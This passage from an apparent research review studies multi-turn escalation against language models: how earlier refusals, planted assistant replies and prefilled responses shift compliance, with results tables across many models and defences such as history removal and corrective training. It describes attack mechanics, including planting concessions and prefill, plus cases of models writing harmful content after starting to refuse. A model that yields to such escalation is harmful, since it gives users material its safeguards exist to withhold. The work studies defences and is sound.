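Here Δ is the minimum evidence that one example provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. If λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the numerators are 8.3 and 3.7, so the formula requires more than twice as many harmful examples as refusals. A safety-trained model starts close to the safe end, so it needs fewer refusals to get there. The theory assumes that earlier examples affect only the weights and that each one counts in full. Bigelow and colleagues later found that each additional example counts for less.

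### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan's experiment complicates this picture. It used refusals that the models produced themselves and followed them with a smaller request.

Each of the 60 target requests asked for a single hedged opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. In another condition, the model first received the larger version of a different item, about an unrelated kind of institution. The remaining two conditions were the direct request and the harmless factual question. Jordan ran every item ten times in each condition on nine models, so each figure below is based on 600 conversations.

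| Model | Direct request | After a harmless factual answer | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
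| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

(The unrelated refusals come from a separate batch of conversations, in which the direct rates were within about 2 points of these.)

Refusing the larger version raised compliance with the smaller one on four Anthropic models. It lowered compliance significantly on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no clear effect on the other two models. An unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, lowered it on five models and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8. The harmless answer lowered compliance on every model, by an average of 17.8 points.

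The harmless answer often lowered compliance as much as a refusal did, so refusals acting as precedents may not explain the falls. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, every kind of earlier exchange nearly eliminated compliance. On Haiku 4.5, compliance was 0.3% after either an unrelated refusal or a polite factual answer. On all nine models, compliance was higher after a no to the larger version than after a yes to the harmless question, the opposite of what we would expect if a yes simply led to a yes and a no to a no.

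However, answering the harmless question was not a concession, and agreeing to a request closer to the target can have the opposite effect on the same model. Jordan reports that Meincke and colleagues' commitment treatment raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 26.2% to 86.1%, whereas the factual question lowered it from 14.2% to 3.7%.

The gain on Opus 5 also includes some conversations that contained a concession. Only 57.5% of its replies to the larger request were clean refusals, and some of the others already supplied the ranking. Opus 5 gave the single opinion at least 97% of the time after those other replies, compared with 42.3% after a clean refusal. The items that drew those other replies were probably easier, so the difference isn't a fair measure of the effect of a partial yes. When Jordan counted only clean refusals and compared similar items, compliance still rose by 27 to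 34 points. Refusing first does seem to increase later compliance on this model, though by somewhat less than the overall gain suggests.

### What a refusal covers

Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy it stated in its last reply, so what it does next depends on how broad its refusal was. If the chatbot declines to write the humiliating speech because it doesn't know the brother-in-law well enough to list his faults, it can still write one mild joke without contradicting itself. But if it declines because it won't make fun of a relative, that reason also rules out the joke.

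When Opus 5 refused the small request directly, two coders (both AI models) agreed in 53 of the 60 cases that the stated reason was a lack of knowledge. An objection to declaring an objective ranking doesn't apply to a single hedged opinion. Jordan had predicted that items refused as wrong in themselves would show no gain, but the coders agreed on that reason for none of the items, so the prediction went untested.

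Jordan then tried requests that models had refused in ten public collections. Nearly all of these asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. For each of six models, Jordan chose requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. This gave 399 model-request pairs, and Jordan ran each once per condition. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the true change could be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise.

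This fits the scope explanation, because a smaller set of instructions still counts as instructions. It also looks much more like ordinary precedent than the first experiment did. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance on every model with at least 20 requests, while a harmless question no longer did. *ALTSTEER* (2026) found similarly little change inside a model. A signal associated with refusal appeared for 93.0% of harmful requests presented alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question on the same topic and its answer.

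What the user asked for mattered far more than any earlier reply. Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and made each one directly four times. The models granted 263 of them all four times. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been granted every time by chance. Jordan didn't test rewordings that still asked for usable material, so some of the change may come from the new wording.

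The scope explanation accounts less well for the differences between models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted the 60 small requests about equally often when asked directly, yet refusing the larger version had opposite effects on them. Jordan attributes this to a separate reaction to having just refused, which varies by model family, but that describes the difference without explaining it. The two models may word their refusals differently. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, offers that covered the smaller request predicted success, but not after Jordan controlled for the content of the request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

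Jordan inferred all of this only from the models' replies, not from their internal workings. AI models wrote most of the 60 items to a single pattern, and Jordan kept only items that Opus 5 had refused at least once. Eight of the nine models were services that their makers can update at any time, so another researcher may not get the same figures.

### Precedent and contrast

The outcome of an earlier case and its content can push a later decision in opposite directions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately with refund and claims requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 41.7 points. With no decisions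 recorded, however, approval was 26.2 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial.

A borderline request may look weak beside strong ones, and this contrast can outweigh the precedent of earlier approvals. When the model saw three strong cases, all correctly marked as approved, approval was 44.1%, compared with 55.1% when it saw no past cases. Jordan's factual question may have worked similarly, making the accusation that followed look worse than it would have alone. An outrageous request could also make a mild one look reasonable, which is how Jordan explains the rise in compliance on the two Opus models after an unrelated refusal. The refusal would then lower compliance while the contrast raised it, and models could differ in which effect was stronger.

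*AMEL* (2026) reports similarly mixed results when models judge a series of items. Their judgements moved towards the tone of the earlier turns when that tone suited the item, and away from it otherwise.

Recorded decisions also affected approval mainly when the past cases closely matched the current request. Changing the decisions moved approval by 42.7 points when the cases were near-copies of that request, but by only 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Most escalating sequences fall somewhere between these two, since each request resembles the last without copying it.

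In all these tests, Yao and colleagues supplied the earlier decisions. They also ran a test in which the model decided three clear-cut cases itself before the borderline one. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after approving all three than after denying all three. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the earlier approvals made the model more generous. Models are not trained to refuse refunds, so these figures may not carry over to harmful requests.

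### How the three explanations fare

The persona account fits the results when the earlier request is the same as the target, or when the assistant refused clearly harmful requests. It can't explain why refusing something raised compliance on four of Jordan's models, unless the assistant's stated reason or the contrast between the requests also counts as evidence. Including those makes the account more realistic, but it then no longer predicts the direction of the effect.

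In the original human experiments, the technique worked only if the smaller favour was a retreat from the larger one. Likewise, all nine of Jordan's models complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated, and the difference was significant for seven. But if a refusal can lead to either consistency or a return concession, the explanation fits almost any result, including opposite reactions in different models.

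Framing remains a serious possible explanation for Jordan's results, because the user's first message and the model's first reply changed together. A demand that dissenters be called fools may make one model less compliant because the user looks hostile, and another more compliant because the later request for a single opinion looks modest by comparison. To separate the effect of the demand from that of the refusal, a researcher could keep the demand and replace the refusal with a neutral placeholder. If Opus 5 still became more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less, their refusals would explain little of the change.

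## What weakens the pull of an earlier reply

Each explanation of escalation suggests a different defence. If models honour commitments as people do, it should help if they think before answering or recognise that someone is using a small favour to get a larger one. If earlier replies act as evidence for the next one, deleting or correcting them should help. If the user's framing is responsible, the model needs to consider what the whole conversation is for, and deleting parts of it could make things worse. Testing these defences therefore also tests the explanations, but only roughly, because some defences would work under more than one explanation.

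### Thinking, and recognising the tactic

Thinking before answering protected Qwen3 models from planted arithmetic errors, but the three reasoning models in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study still complied far more often after an easier request. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Instant followed its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, at a rate of 82%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons for longer. The test covers all kinds of rules, so it is weak evidence about escalation in particular.

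Meincke and Shapiro observed that models comply less when they detect a persuasion tactic. This fits the commitment and framing accounts equally well. Under the framing account, a model that infers the user's goal will interpret the target request differently, even if its own earlier replies have no effect on its compliance.

A sharper test would tell the model that having helped earlier doesn't oblige it to continue, without mentioning the user's purpose. That should lower compliance if commitment is the cause and change little if framing is. But telling a model how to treat its earlier replies may not be enough. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, gave Qwen3-8B maths problems one piece at a time. The model solved 65.9% of them, compared with 90.2% when it received each problem whole. Their "reset-then-answer" prompt raised the lower figure only to 72.8%,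 and their "defer-until-complete" prompt raised it to 67.0%.

### Removing the earlier replies

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing conversation history, using 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models answered the user's messages again with different amounts of the history, and GPT-5 compared these answers with ones based on the full history. The table shows how many models gave answers that matched or came close to the full-history ones.

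| What the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange and the new message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models can therefore do without most of their earlier words, but quality fell modestly when they lost all of them. Of the messages, 36.4% made sense without the history. The earlier replies came from the model the user had originally talked to, so most were planted rather than written by the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, replacing them with placeholders often worked about as well as keeping the full conversation.

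Earlier replies misled GPT-5.2 in 14.3% of turns, which came from 59 of 150 conversations. The most common problem in these turns was that the model continued its previous task or style despite a new instruction. Qwen3-4B made the same kind of mistake when a user asked it to reflect on some code and it wrote another version of the code. This differs from a precedent effect because the user wanted the model to switch tasks, whereas the user in an escalating sequence wants it to keep going.

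Both studies concern ordinary tasks, and Huang and colleagues filtered out toxic conversations. There still seems to be no test that removes only the assistant's replies from a harmful conversation and leaves each user message in place. Ha and colleagues also merged the user's messages into one prompt. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one exchange at a time from conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, then had the model answer the last message again. The new answer was safe after 47.1% of the removals. But each removal also took out the user's message, and some answers would have changed by chance.

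The missing test would need a carefully chosen placeholder. Huang and colleagues used "[Response provided]" and told the model that it marked a turn already answered. That is harmless if the model did answer. If it had refused, the placeholder would make the refusal look like a concession, which alone could make the model more compliant. "Acknowledged", which replaced replies in an earlier experiment, has a similar problem. A blank turn or a neutral note that the text is missing would be safer, although a model might react to those too. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for writing garbage after Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with unrelated text.

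### Training a model not to rely on its earlier replies

Lin and colleagues also trained the influence of earlier replies out of a model. They used two copies of it. One copy, the student, received a maths problem in pieces and replied after each piece, often with a premature guess. The other copy, the teacher, saw the complete problem in a single message and none of the guesses. The student then wrote its final answer, and training moved its prediction for each next word towards the teacher's. The quantity that training reduced was

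average over t of D( p_student(· | h, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_teacher(· | c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here h is the conversation with the earlier replies, c is the complete problem, and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the part of the answer the student has already written. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. The teacher never changes and has no extra mathematical knowledge, so the student mainly learns to answer as it would have if its own guesses were not in the conversation.

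After this training, Qwen3-8B solved 82.5% of the maths problems given in pieces, up from 65.9%, and did no worse on complete ones. Its average score on other tasks given in pieces, such as coding and summarising, rose from 36.9 to 49.8, although it had trained only on maths. The maths gains were much smaller for Qwen3-4B (1.7 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (7.0 points).

Lin and colleagues then gave Qwen3-8B complete problems and added a wrong answer.

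| What the model saw | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| The problem and a wrong solution planted in an assistant turn | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| The problem and a wrong hint from the user | 63.1% | 88.3% |

A single planted reply lowered the untrained model's score by 57 points, and training removed nearly all of that drop. The wrong solution planted in that reply lowered the score about twice as much as the user's wrong hint. The two additions had different formats, and Lin and colleagues warn against using them to compare trust in the two roles, so the difference may not mean that models trust their own supposed words more than the user's. Training also made the model resistant to the user's wrong hint, so it may have learned to check any suggested answer against the problem.

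The same method could separate a precedent effect from framing. The teacher would read only the user's messages from an escalating sequence, while the student would read the whole conversation. If the student learned to answer the target request as the teacher does, its earlier concessions would no longer affect its answer, but the user's framing would still have its full effect. Any success the sequence still had after training would then have to come from the user's messages. Lin and colleagues did not try this, and Ha and colleagues' results suggest that much of the success might remain.

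### Correcting unsafe replies

Another approach is to train the model to prefer better replies to the same conversations. He et al. took conversations in which a model had ended up giving harmful answers, rewrote the unsafe replies, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the new versions. In one version of the training, they rewrote only the replies to the final, directly harmful request, while in the other they also rewrote replies to the earlier requests that had helped lead to the final answer.

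| Training | Average attack success, three multi-turn methods | School-level maths | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 86.5% | 34.2% |
| Final replies rewritten | 9.6% | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| Final and earlier replies rewritten | 9.0% | 84.5% | 35.6% |

(The separate rates for the untrained model average 62.2%, not the published 58.6%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

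Teaching the model to refuse at the end produced nearly all of the improvement. Also rewriting the earlier concessions reduced attack success by only another 0.6 points. If concessions have a strong pull, training on the last reply can apparently overcome that pull without preventing the concessions. But the model may also have become stricter about the earlier requests, since both versions of the training made it refuse more harmful requests in single messages.

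The method's side effects are unclear. He and colleagues say the full method avoids needless refusals, but maths and science tests can't show that, because they give a model no reason to refuse. A better measure would be how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, preferably late in a long conversation on a sensitive subject.

The wording of the rewritten replies could affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares kinds of refusal in safety training. Models trained on examples that gave only a reason for declining, or a refusal written for the particular request, complied more often with harmless requests that looked harmful. This agrees with Jordan's suggestion that the scope of a refusal matters, since a stock apology could apply to almost any request.

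### Stopping after starting to comply

Qi and colleagues train a model to stop partway through a harmful reply, using examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason before they answer, training them to recover when their own reasoning has become unsafe. In one example, a user asks for a fabricated news article. The original model's reasoning goes straight to planning the headline and false quotations, and the model then writes the article. The trained model's reasoning addresses the ethics of the request from the start, and the model refuses. The training therefore seems to have prevented the unsafe reasoning as well as taught the model to recover from it.

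Recovery of this kind is a useful check on self-consistency pressure, because the model has to go against what it has just written, but it may not carry over to an escalating sequence. A model that abandons a harmful article halfway is correcting a mistake in its current task. In the birthday example, neither joke is a mistake, and the chatbot only has to decline the speech.

A model that starts by refusing doesn't always keep refusing either. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) studied a coding model after further training on harmful examples. On 68 harmful requests, it had a fairly strong tendency to open with a refusal, but it went on to produce harmful content for 52 of them. A simple pull towards consistency would have made it keep refusing. Training on harmful examples may have made this model unusual, but the result shows why a defence that protects only the first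 few words of a refusal can fail.

Developers can also stop users from writing the start of the model's reply, the method Qi and colleagues used to draw out harmful answers. Anthropic used to recommend this technique to programmers. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes prefilling as a way to enforce a format or keep Claude in character during role play, which deliberately uses the pull of earlier words. Newer Claude models no longer accept prefilled replies. Agno's software for building AI agents now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant turn, according to the company's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

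This blocks the most direct route, but people can still plant replies in earlier turns. Anthropic explains how to include a turn from another company's model. It introduced its check on edited histories to stop people from copying its models' abilities, not to prevent planted concessions.

### Judging the whole conversation

On the framing account, models should pay more attention to the conversation history, because an innocent-looking question can mean something quite different after a message about wanting to hurt someone. *Safety Across Multi-Conversation Contexts Improves Significantly With Temporal Reasoning* (2026), a summary of a post by OpenAI, reports that safety improved when models used earlier turns to interpret later ones. In long conversations, the improvement was up to 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and up to 16% in those involving harm to others. These figures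 support the view that the user's words carry important evidence, but they don't show whether the model's own replies had been making things worse.

Other defences leave the judgement to a separate system. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) lists several, including TurnGate, which decides when to block a conversation, and D-Judge, which changes the model's replies to interrupt an attack. D-Judge could in principle work under any of the explanations, because a changed reply sets a different precedent, offers less material, and reveals less to the questioner.

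OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, now gives more weight to context. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This treats the history as evidence about the user, whereas a rule about precedent would tell the model how much weight to give its own past agreement.

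The Model Spec revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and effect. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Reading more of the history only partly conflicts with deleting it, because a separate model could judge the user's purpose from the user's messages alone, without seeing the concessions. Llama Guard 3 caught somewhat more of Ha and colleagues' harmful conversations when it read only the user's messages. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a similar method for ordinary tasks. One model works out what the user wants from the user's messages, checks the assistant's earlier work against that, and restarts the conversation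 with only the work that passes. On difficult coding tasks given in pieces, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%.

### What a model loses without consistency

In the same paper, deleting a model's earlier turns reduced every model's score to 0% on a test of using software tools to solve customers' telephone problems, because only those turns recorded the results of the model's actions. Restarting the conversation from a summary prevented the zero scores, but models still scored 7 to 12 points lower than with the full history, a difference that could be chance in so small a test.

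Earlier replies can also contain promises that make a model safer. For example, the agreement to have evidence checked may have made Boots's agent more cautious, so deleting it to avoid a bad precedent might have removed a safeguard. A defence that removes every assistant turn would also delete the model's earlier refusals, as Weng and colleagues' attack does.

Training carries a similar risk if it teaches a model to ignore its earlier replies altogether. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving their trained model tasks that required information from an earlier assistant turn. Its accuracy was 82.5%, the same as on the original tasks, so it could still use such information. This was one narrow test, and it didn't involve promises or refusals.

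Huang and colleagues trained a small program to decide, message by message, whether a model needed its earlier replies. With the program, the model kept more than 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% as much text. But the program was trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and a judge of quality may give no credit for keeping an old refusal that makes the next answer less helpful.

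One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies may be a better compromise. A summary can record that the chatbot declined to joke about the man's divorce, or that it wrote a joke about his hair loss, without repeating the joke. Summaries would also help to explain any precedent effect, because they show that the model agreed but remove most of the material that the speech could reuse. If compliance with the target request stayed high after researchers summarised the concessions, the agreement itself would be the more likely cause. If compliance fell to the level seen with the replies removed, the material or form of the original replies probably mattered more.
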